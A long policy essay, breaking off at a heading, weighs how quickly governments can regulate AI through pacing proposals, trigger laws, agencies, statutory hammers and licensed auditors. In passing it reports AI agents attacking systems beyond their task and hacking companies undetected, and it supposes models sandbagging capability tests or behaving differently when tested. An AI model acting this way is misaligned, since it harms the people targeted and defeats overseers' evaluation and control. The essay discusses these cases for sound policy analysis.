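Waiting is safest if AI's effects arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of these effects will be slow. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades.

The argument depends on separating four things. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society. Invention can be very fast without making the other three fast. Factories had electric power for decades before it raised productivity much, because the big gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and trained workers differently.

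Adoption is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool, made by the software company Epic, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests included information from after the diagnosis. Hospitals discovered the problem by using the tool, which is the kind of learning that has value in the option model, but their patients bore the risk.

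Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, but the argument that trying a tool is different from reorganizing work around it still holds.

Adoption is slow partly because of government rules. The FDA supervises medical devices, for example, and the AI Act restricts high-risk uses. Defenders of waiting can't argue that slow adoption makes rules unnecessary, because existing rules help keep it slow.

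In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. AI companions and the harms of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. The election manipulation that many people predicted had not happened when they wrote, though that was before the 2026 American midterms. A legislature that had tried to prevent all the expected harms might have written rules for the wrong ones. They conclude that policymakers must "react nimbly" to effects that nobody can foresee. This is a reason to avoid early rules, but it gives little support to keeping institutions slow.

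Narayanan and Kapoor also reject probability estimates like the model's *p*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of many crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection matters most when the possible harm is large. In the model without repeal, acting beats waiting when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *H*). With *C* = 10 and *H* = 1,000, that is about 1%, so a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% should wait and one who puts it at 10% should act. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that help under many assumptions and have a low *C* in the model, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical staff in government.

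### Attackers don't wait for adoption

The journalist Thompson challenged the "normal technology" view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that AI will change the job market slowly, but he thinks its cyber and biological risks are different enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. For these dangers, their case depends on whether defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do.

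Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay experts to find flaws in hospital software and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, instead of trying to keep powerful models out of reach. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on models to delay access by only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up with the best closed ones. Restrictions also burden people who have done nothing wrong.

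The best example that supporters of careful procedure have is a 1995 bill. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. If the first draft had become law within a week, it could have applied to chemistry teachers and journalists. The delay gave people time to notice the mistake before it became law.

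But resilience also needs government action, such as passing budgets, coordinating agencies and warning hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the federal government's poor record at this on decades of accumulating "veto points" and procedure, and think the resulting paralysis makes unilateral action by the president more tempting. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends slow government in general, because the procedures that delay bad restrictions also delay the defenses that would make those restrictions unnecessary.

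Their latest statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), takes a middle position. It argues that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. It accepts that slowing change can gain valuable time, but objects to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

The view has acknowledged limits. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the framework is right unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. The argument is therefore a poor reason to delay such laws.

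### How many people should have to agree

Governments are often slow because many people have to agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained what those people gain and lose in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which later votes that person would win or lose, and set out two costs in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*.

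External costs are the harms a person expects from decisions that others make against that person's interests. They are highest when any single member can commit the whole group, and they fall as more people must agree. They reach zero when everyone must agree, since each person can block a decision. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people must agree. The best decision rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

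The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise most steeply as the required majority nears unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, a member who demands too much can't block it, because its supporters can seek another member's vote instead. If it needs all 100, every member can hold out for a bigger share of the benefits. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock grant that dictatorship takes the least time and effort, and that there is some truth in the popular idea of efficient dictators. But the dictator's subjects have no protection against harmful decisions.

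Buchanan and Tullock drew curves without numbers, but a simple formula illustrates the trade-off. Let *k* be the share of members who must agree, *E* the size of the external costs and *D* the size of the decision costs. Suppose the total cost is *E*(1 − *k*)² + *Dk*². The total is lowest when *k* = *E*/(*E* + *D*).

With *E* = 60 and *D* = 40, 60% of members should have to agree. Fast technology raises *D* by making bargaining harder, because harm can grow while the members negotiate. If *D* doubles to 80, the best share falls to about 43%, which in practice means letting a smaller body decide. High stakes raise *E*, which pushes the best share up. If *E* doubles to 120 while *D* stays at 40, the best share is 75%. If both double, it is 60% again. AI plausibly raises both, so its speed alone isn't enough reason for a country to loosen its procedures.

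Buchanan and Tullock's definition of decision costs mostly concerns bargaining, though it includes the cost of bargains that never happen, so counting harm from delay stretches it. The answer also depends on the shapes of the cost curves. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that the rule with the lowest total cost may be unanimity, that leaving the matter to private choice may be better than any vote, and that several thresholds may be equally good. If both costs changed in straight lines, the best rule would be one person deciding or everyone agreeing, unless one cost rose exactly as fast as the other fell.

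Buchanan and Tullock's theory gives a good reason not to use one procedure for every decision. They saw nothing special about a 51% majority, and thought people would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or rights. A rule that makes AI companies report accidents imposes little on anyone, so a small body might safely adopt it. A power to shut down companies or monitor what citizens do with AI could do much more damage, which would justify a broader vote.

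A rule that requires broad agreement protects people only against the government. If one party blocks a proposal to restrain a dangerous product, the product can still harm the public. Buchanan and Tullock allowed for this by comparing the cost of deciding collectively with the cost of leaving a matter in private hands. A veto therefore offers less protection when private AI development can do more damage.

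### Are more people more likely to be right?

Slow procedures may also produce better judgments, because more people check them. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for larger groups in 1785. Suppose a question has one correct answer, each member of a group is more likely than not to find it, and the members make mistakes independently. Then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, with accuracy approaching 100%.

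If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three members is right about 78% of the time, and a vote of 11 about 92%. Going from one member to three adds eight percentage points, but going from nine to 11 adds only two. If members are wrong more often than right, adding members makes the group less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right only about 25% of the time.

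Condorcet's theorem applies to majority votes, so it doesn't automatically support consensus. Suppose the same 11 members, each right 70% of the time, vote on whether to adopt a proposed rule.

| Votes needed out of 11 | Chance that a good rule passes | Chance that a bad rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 8% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 2% | About 2 in a million |

Unanimity blocks almost every rule, good or bad. Real negotiators talk and make trades before they vote, so a consensus body would pass more than 2% of good rules. The pattern still explains why vetoes tend to appeal to people who fear bad rules and not to people who fear inaction.

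The members' mistakes are also rarely independent. Suppose that in 20% of cases a company's safety tests are misleading, all 11 members rely on them, and everyone gets the answer wrong. In the other 80%, each member is right 87.5% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time, compared with 92% if their mistakes were independent. Adding members couldn't raise this above 80%, because they would all rely on the same tests. A slower process would help only if officials used the time to get evidence from a source other than the company.

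## The case for slowing AI development instead

The arguments for fast and for slow government both take the pace of AI as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, Dario Amodei instead proposes that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work and public debate can catch up. How much AI changes while lawmakers write a law depends on the ratio of lawmaking time to doubling time, so slower development could help as much as a faster Congress would.

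He calls this "pacing". Companies would continue training but take enough time to align their models, which means getting them to behave as intended, and outside testers would confirm that they had done so.

### Why he changed his mind

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying those models to learn how to prevent such dangers, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

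Two things changed Amodei's view. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up AI research at Anthropic and its rivals. Then a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet. This forecast is his own judgment, extrapolated largely from a single incident that did little damage.

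He now thinks current models can teach researchers a lot about how training goes wrong. If a slowdown gave companies an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. The time would also allow for public debate. The economics blog Noahpinion suggests also using it to improve security around biology labs, which doesn't depend on AI companies.

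### What he proposes

His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each AI company with roughly an employee's access. They would examine training as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Without them, nobody outside could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and a White House accord has since encouraged other companies to do something similar.

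Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, to the extent that they could check compliance.

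Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on November 30 with an outline for a federal law, which the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarizes most fully in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block a model's training or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and companies would have to show matching gains in safety before they trained or deployed models above set levels of ability.

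The remaining rule is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). During the wait, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work, which gives that work a head start.

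Anthropic also postponed training its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). At a four-month doubling time, the six-week postponement equals about a third of one doubling.

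### How much a waiting period would slow AI

The length of the wait matters, and it would matter more later. Suppose a company can't start building its next model until the wait is over, and building takes 120 days. If AI research assistants cut the building time to 20 days, the same wait would make up a larger share of the time between models.

| Waiting period | New models a year if building takes 120 days | New models a year if building takes 20 days |
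|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 18 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 11 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.3 |

If a model takes 120 days to build, Anthropic's 14-day wait barely changes the number of new models. If it takes 20 days, a 90-day wait cuts that number by more than four-fifths. This supports Amodei's claim that a wait could stop self-improvement from running out of control, even if it does little to slow ordinary progress.

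The table overstates the effect, because a company's staff and its older models can keep working on the next model during the wait. A company could also release many small improvements, none large enough to count as "significantly more capable". To prevent this, officials would need a reliable way to measure capability and keep it current.

### Rivals, critics and the president

Amodei's competitors quickly said they agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. But METR found that Anthropic's development was speeding up despite Amodei's calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development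 amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The day before Amodei's second essay came out, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, questioned the companies' motives the day after Amodei's first essay appeared. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he told companies frightened by their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that they had a selfish reason to do so, since they could be liable for huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and he suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. Anthropic later did slow down without permission, which partly supports his view. But it chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one that Amodei recommends for everybody. That gap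 roughly indicates how much competition shortens a voluntary wait, and it is the best evidence in the dispute that voluntary action won't be enough.

The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but still doesn't trust him to set the pace. Karpf observes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, which went ahead in November. His sharpest criticism is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that evaluators who are present by invitation are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. They would also earn far less than the engineers beside them, so many would apply for jobs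 at the AI company.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment fit Karpf's worry. The second essay answers part of it, because a law would make evaluators compulsory and let testers block a model. The law wouldn't settle who pays the evaluators. Karpf also objects to letting companies design their own regulation, and he cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, on how much more the agency could do with its existing powers.

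Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's theory that a leading company with good safety practices gets its competitors to match its standard. He thinks Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that trying to stay in the lead makes the others hurry. He notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

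Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that the country needed only a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, has also dismissed the risks as overblown. Public opinion doesn't explain the government's reluctance, since 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center.

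### How long America can slow down alone

Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Amodei takes this objection to slowing down more seriously than any other. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's.

A lead of that size limits how long the United States can slow down by itself. Suppose American companies are 12 months from building dangerously capable models, and Chinese companies are 21 months away. If the American companies take 21 months instead, they gain nine months for safety work and lose their entire lead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants is longer than the lead he describes, so his plan works only if China also slows down or the United States can widen its lead.

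Amodei wants to try both talks and tighter controls on chip exports. The two policies probably interfere with each other, since China has less reason to trust a country that is trying to hold it back. But a country that is falling behind may see more value in a deal that slows the leader. In the second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement on the pace of AI development.

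Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has shown it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why the American government would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these factors.

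The answer to his last question affects whether a deal is possible at all. A government that thinks the winner gets everything would race whatever the other did, so an agreement between two such governments would need penalties harsh enough to change that. A government that fears losing control of its own systems is more likely to prefer slowing down as long as the other does too, and an agreement between two governments with that preference would mainly need proof that both were complying.

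Some limits are easier to verify than others. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a foreign government has some chance of noticing it. But the waiting period that Amodei calls "promising" restricts what researchers do with a model inside their own offices. A foreign government could hardly check that without inspectors in the building, and neither country is likely to welcome the other's inspectors.

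### People who want AI development to stop

Some critics think slowing down would only postpone disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system goals that are safe for people, and that any company that built one with methods like today's would kill everyone, however careful it was. They want an international ban. A ban on superintelligence is among several loose proposals in Washington, but Garekar found no firm plan behind any of them.

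Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and sick people would wait longer for treatments. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore largely about whether alignment research can succeed in the extra time a slowdown would provide. Experiments on today's models can inform that question but not yet settle it.

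A halt would be easier to verify than a slowdown, because inspectors would only need to find out whether a forbidden training run was taking place, not whether a permitted one was going too fast. But a halt would require more from governments at the start, because every country able to build the forbidden systems would have to join.

### Slowing AI down takes a fast decision

In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. His plan for pacing AI still depends on those institutions, because Congress has to pass the speed limit and AI keeps improving at full speed until it does.

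Suppose capability doubles every four months, and a law would lengthen the doubling time to eight months. Without the law, capability doubles 12 times in four years, growing about 4,100-fold. If the law takes effect after 24 months, there are nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. If it takes effect after six months, there are 6.75 doublings, or about 108-fold growth. Each month of delay permanently adds an eighth of a doubling.

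Once the law is in force, though, the next law that takes two years to pass would have to deal with an 8-fold change instead of a 64-fold one. To that extent, people who favor pacing need the government to pass the first law quickly, but later laws can take longer.

Some later decisions would still have to be quick. Parliaments can't judge whether each new model is significantly more capable, whether its safety has kept up, or whether a 60-day wait is still long enough, so an agency would need delegated powers and expert staff. But the default would change in the public's favor. At present, companies carry on when officials are slow. If a company needed clearance before training, it would have to wait, and the industry would press for faster decisions.

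Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 makes the first decision harder to time. If a slowdown is worth most when models are advanced enough to study, the best time for it is shortly before dangerous models arrive. A legislature that needs two years to act would have to start well before the evidence that convinced Amodei existed. For a warning in summer 2026, it would have had to start in 2024, when Amodei himself thought a detailed law would probably miss the worst risks.

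Companies and states can act sooner. Anthropic announced its own measures 11 weeks after the first essay, and a state with a united government could impose a waiting period on companies that do business there. Neither can bind China, whereas an international agreement could, but it would also need a foreign government's consent.

In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the pseudonymous writer josefely (2026) explains why one country slowing down alone doesn't work and sketches how the two could slow down together. In the sketch, they begin only after a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to change both governments' minds. They would then have to negotiate terms and train inspectors while the systems that had alarmed them were still improving.

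## The case for deciding in advance

A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can still respond to a new danger within days if it passes the law before the danger appears. The law names a condition, such as a test result or a date, and states what must happen once that condition is met. Legislators then do most of the slow work while AI systems are still too weak to do the harm in question, and nobody has to negotiate terms in the weeks after an incident reveals the danger.

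Deciding in advance works because a law can change what happens when politicians do nothing. Normally the existing rule stays in force until enough of them agree to replace it. But a legislature can also write a law so that, if politicians do nothing, a stricter rule takes effect or an old one expires.

### Triggers

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes that legislators pass laws now for several possible futures, each taking effect only if a trigger, a condition fixed in advance, is met. One set of laws would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if AI destroyed many jobs, and a different set would apply if employment grew. Skladany also suggests sliding scales, which tighten a rule gradually as some measurement rises. For example, fewer people would be allowed to use medical research models as the models became more powerful.

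AI companies have already made similar promises, known as if-then commitments. A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will add safeguards that stop consumers from getting that help. Skladany thinks these promises fall short because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide how much safety is enough.

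A trigger law may be easier to pass than an ordinary one. A legislator who doubts that AI will ever break into hospital networks gives up little by voting for a rule that applies only if it can. The option model from the case for waiting shows what such a law is worth. A rule costs *C*, the risk is real with probability *p*, and a real risk does harm *H* while the public goes without the rule. Suppose the trigger misses a real danger with probability *m* and fires at a harmless system with probability *f*. After a miss, the government suffers *H* and then adopts the rule anyway. The expected cost is:

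*p*(*C* + *mH*) + (1 − *p*)*fC*

Waiting amounts to a trigger that never fires, and acting now to one that always fires. With *p* = 0.3 and *C* = 10, the costs are:

| Trigger | Expected cost if *H* = 10 | Expected cost if *H* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Misses half of real dangers, fires at a fifth of harmless systems | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Never fires (waiting) | 6 | 15 |
| Always fires (acting now) | 10 | 10 |

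A perfect trigger is far better than either waiting or acting now. A mediocre one is barely better than waiting when the harm is small, and slightly worse than acting now when the harm is large. So the case for triggers depends mostly on how well officials can measure the danger. Skladany's employment trigger seems to measure it poorly, because an ordinary recession could set it off.

Adaptive laws can reduce flexibility, because a legislature slow enough to need triggers will also be slow to fix a bad trigger. Skladany's view that they lose no flexibility, since legislators can always amend them, is too optimistic.

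### One law, from test to penalty

To illustrate the steps, suppose that Brell, the invented country whose parliament took eight months to respond to voice-cloning fraud, passes a law on hacking by AI. Large developers must test each new model on 40 simulated break-ins before anyone uses it, even inside the company, and repeat the test every month. If a model succeeds at 20 or more, the developer must tell the regulator within two days, keep the model away from customers and guard its weights more closely. These limits last until a licensed tester confirms that the safeguards work. Every developer must also write and rehearse a plan for doing this.

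Suppose a training update makes a model good enough to reach 20 successes. The next monthly test comes two weeks later and scoring takes another week, so the limits apply after about three weeks. Without the law, Brell would face the same delays as it did with the fraud.

| Lag | No law in place | Trigger law in place |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1 month | About 3 weeks |
| Decision | 8 months | None, because parliament decided earlier |
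| Implementation | 2 months | 2 days, if the developer has prepared |
| Correction | 8 months | 8 months, unless the regulator may adjust the test |

The law removes the decision lag and most of the implementation lag. It does little to speed up recognition, which still depends on frequent, well-designed tests, and nothing to speed up correction. If the 40 break-ins turn out to be too easy, harmless models will stay off the market until parliament votes again.

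Enforcement adds further delay. If a developer disputes its score or hides it, the regulator would need an inspector or a whistleblower, and then a court case. The law should state what happens to the model in the meantime. Keeping the limits in force during the dispute gives the developer a reason to want a quick ruling, because delay hurts it. If a court suspends the limits, delay hurts the public instead, and a later fine can't undo the theft of the model's weights.

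### Developers can shape the tests

A developer can influence its score without lying. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of succeeding at each break-in, so it should reach the threshold of 20 out of 40. It would still score below 20 about 21% of the time by chance. If the developer could run the test three times and report the lowest score, it would escape the rule about half the time. Counting the highest score instead would be unfair to weaker models, because one with a 45% chance at each break-in would reach 20 at least once in about 68% of cases. Pooling all three tests would reduce the stronger model's chance of escaping the rule to about 12% and the weaker model's chance of being caught by it to about 16%. Details like these affect how often the law works, and the companies that run the tests understand them better than most legislators.

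A developer could also train a model to do badly on the kinds of break-in the test includes. Secret tasks chosen by an outside tester would make this harder, but they wouldn't stop a model from recognizing a test and behaving differently.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a new model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) points out that developers already adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and that continual learning may make the idea of a single fixed model outdated. He would rather regulate the company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. That would close some loopholes, but policymakers would still have to choose something measurable as the trigger.

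### Dangers that nobody listed

A trigger can cover only the dangers that people foresaw when they wrote it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since 2026, requires AI companies to report "critical safety incidents". By September 2026, AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) therefore asked for advice on widening the definition to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

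One remedy is a broad emergency power. In November, an official report recommended that California be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such a power could cover a danger that no one foresaw. But it brings back some decision lag, because an official has to judge whether there is an emergency, and the official could misuse it. A legislature could limit the risk of misuse by making each order expire after, say, 60 days unless legislators vote to extend it.

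### Delegation to an agency

A legislature can also delegate the details to an expert agency, which can update them without a new law. Central banks set interest rates this way.

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes such a plan for AI, proposed by Senator Mark Kelly. Technical, defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and set the safeguards that each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already follow a similar system. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards. They could later revise a bad test much faster than Brell's parliament could, which is the main advantage of delegation over a trigger written into law.

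An agency may still fail to use its power, as the European Commission did when it left its computing threshold unchanged for months. It may also lack the money to do its job. Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, notes that the U.S. government's AI testing center gets roughly $10 million a year, while the FDA's oversight of drugs costs $2.1 billion.

Ball worries more about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the groups that lobby it. AI companies know far more than their regulators, who tend to defer to them. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could also press a single AI regulator to block products that compete with them. Ball concludes that government shouldn't have a monopoly on regulation. Kornbluh also fears capture, but she wants a stronger agency with its own funding and specific duties that citizens can enforce in court. The Supreme Court has made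 such an agency harder to protect by letting presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

### Deadlines with default rules

Agencies can be slow too, so legislatures often give them deadlines. Deadlines may do little when missing them has no consequences. In 2010, for example, Congress ordered financial regulators to write rules on bankers' pay within nine months, but they have never finished any.

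Congress can write a penalty for missing a deadline into the statute, a stronger tool that Hickey (2018), in *Agency Delay*, suggests for cases where timing matters most. One version, which American lawyers call a hammer, is a default rule that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. Kornbluh wants a hammer for AI and cites the law on hazardous waste as a precedent.

In 1984, frustrated that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been slow to regulate the dumping of hazardous waste, Congress banned companies from burying listed wastes after certain dates. Companies could still bury wastes that they had first treated to standards the EPA had to write. If the EPA missed the final deadline, companies couldn't legally bury the remaining wastes. The industry therefore had a strong reason to help the agency finish, and the EPA met the May 1990 deadline.

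For wastes that the EPA listed later, Congress set a deadline of six months but no automatic ban. The EPA missed those deadlines, according to its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. An environmental group sued, and the EPA was still issuing the overdue standards in 1998. Because the same agency was running the same program, this is good evidence that the automatic ban made a difference, although six months was also a much shorter deadline. The EPA met the 1990 deadline, but a court found some of the resulting standards inadequate, and the agency had to reconsider them.

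The design of the default matters as much as the deadline. In the earlier example of veto players, four players who favored 6, 4, 2.5 and 1 on a scale of strictness couldn't agree to change a rule at 2. If an earlier law moves the rule to 5 on a fixed date, they can't agree to change that either, so whoever wrote the default has chosen the outcome. If the default is 8, which is stricter than any of them wants, all four would accept any point from 4 to 8 instead. A very strict default therefore makes the players bargain. The player at 6 would also block a repeal, as long as that player prefers 8 to going back to 2. But if all the players want a postponement, they can vote for one, as European legislators did with parts of the AI Act.

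Hammers may also protect rules from court challenges. Since 2024, American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which makes it easier for companies to overturn rules. If a court strikes down an ordinary rule, the company usually goes back to having no rule, but with a hammer it may face the stricter default instead.

Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. One part set strict mortgage lending standards that would take effect automatically if a new consumer agency didn't write its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the agency detailed data, the agency adjusted its rules for small loans, and nobody sued. Mortgage companies later defended those rules before the Supreme Court.

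Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit the debit card fees that shops pay, but set no default limit. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment, then settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. Lipton suspects the Fed feared a lawsuit from the banks. A court struck down the rule in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

But the lawsuit came from shops, which wanted a lower cap. A strict default might have given them more reason to sue, since winning would have brought the default back. Strict defaults, or hammers, may change who goes to court more than they reduce the number of lawsuits. They are still useful if the aim is to stop companies from escaping regulation altogether.

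*Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill, 1995) found that a hammer in a food-labeling law, a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, pushed the FDA to settle the main issues and strengthened it against both food companies and the rest of the government. But a hammer can take staff away from other work, and its timetable is rigid. An AI hammer would have another drawback, because legislators would have to write the default before they knew what the technology could do. A general duty, such as outside testing before release, would therefore be a safer default than a compute threshold.

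### Sunset clauses and soft law

A law with a sunset clause lapses unless legislators renew it. This suits rules that will probably become outdated, such as a computing threshold. But deadlock can cause a useful law to lapse, and legislators can renew a bad one without looking at it closely.

Soft law consists of standards, codes and promises that nobody has to obey. A company, an industry group or an international summit can adopt them in weeks, because objectors don't have to sign. Kornbluh thinks soft law has failed for AI. She lists company promises, from those made at the 2024 summit in Seoul to a "morally binding" White House accord in September 2026, and contrasts them with cases such as a chatbot that told a biosecurity expert how to release a superbug. She doesn't show that the chatbot's maker had broken a particular promise, and part of the difficulty is that vague promises are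 hard to break.

Soft law is more useful when a binding law backs it. A statute can require companies to publish their own safety plans, as California's does, and punish them for ignoring those plans. Courts can also consider a widely accepted standard when deciding whether a company was negligent. The experts who write the standard can then update it quickly without the legislature having to act again.

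### Licensed private auditors

Instead of a single regulator, Ball proposes a market of private ones, an idea largely from a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under his plan, a legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Each body writes its own safety standards. AI companies may choose a body, which audits them once a year and certifies those that meet its standards. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified company's model can't sue the company unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

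Companies might choose the most lenient auditor. If an auditor ignores violations, the commission can revoke its license, and then every company it certified loses its legal protection. Ball hopes this will make companies avoid lax auditors. But if most of the industry used the same auditor, revoking its license would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate. He also accepts that auditors would need to hire people from AI companies, who might own shares in those companies, and suggests requiring them to sell their shares.

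Private auditors can change a standard without waiting for a legislature or a formal rulemaking, so the plan shortens the time it takes to decide on technical rules. Yearly audits do less to speed up noticing problems, since capability could grow eightfold between audits. Reckless companies could also stay out of the plan and accept the risk of lawsuits.

California has adopted part of this model. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law to set up licensed verification organizations. His executive order was meant to speed up that work, but it gave the state until May 1, 2027, to publish the application rules, so about two doublings will pass before the first auditor can apply. The November report, on which Hadfield advised, would go further than Ball by requiring independent checks at every stage of training and release. The report has no legal force yet, but Newsroom America's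 *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation.

### Using AI to decide faster

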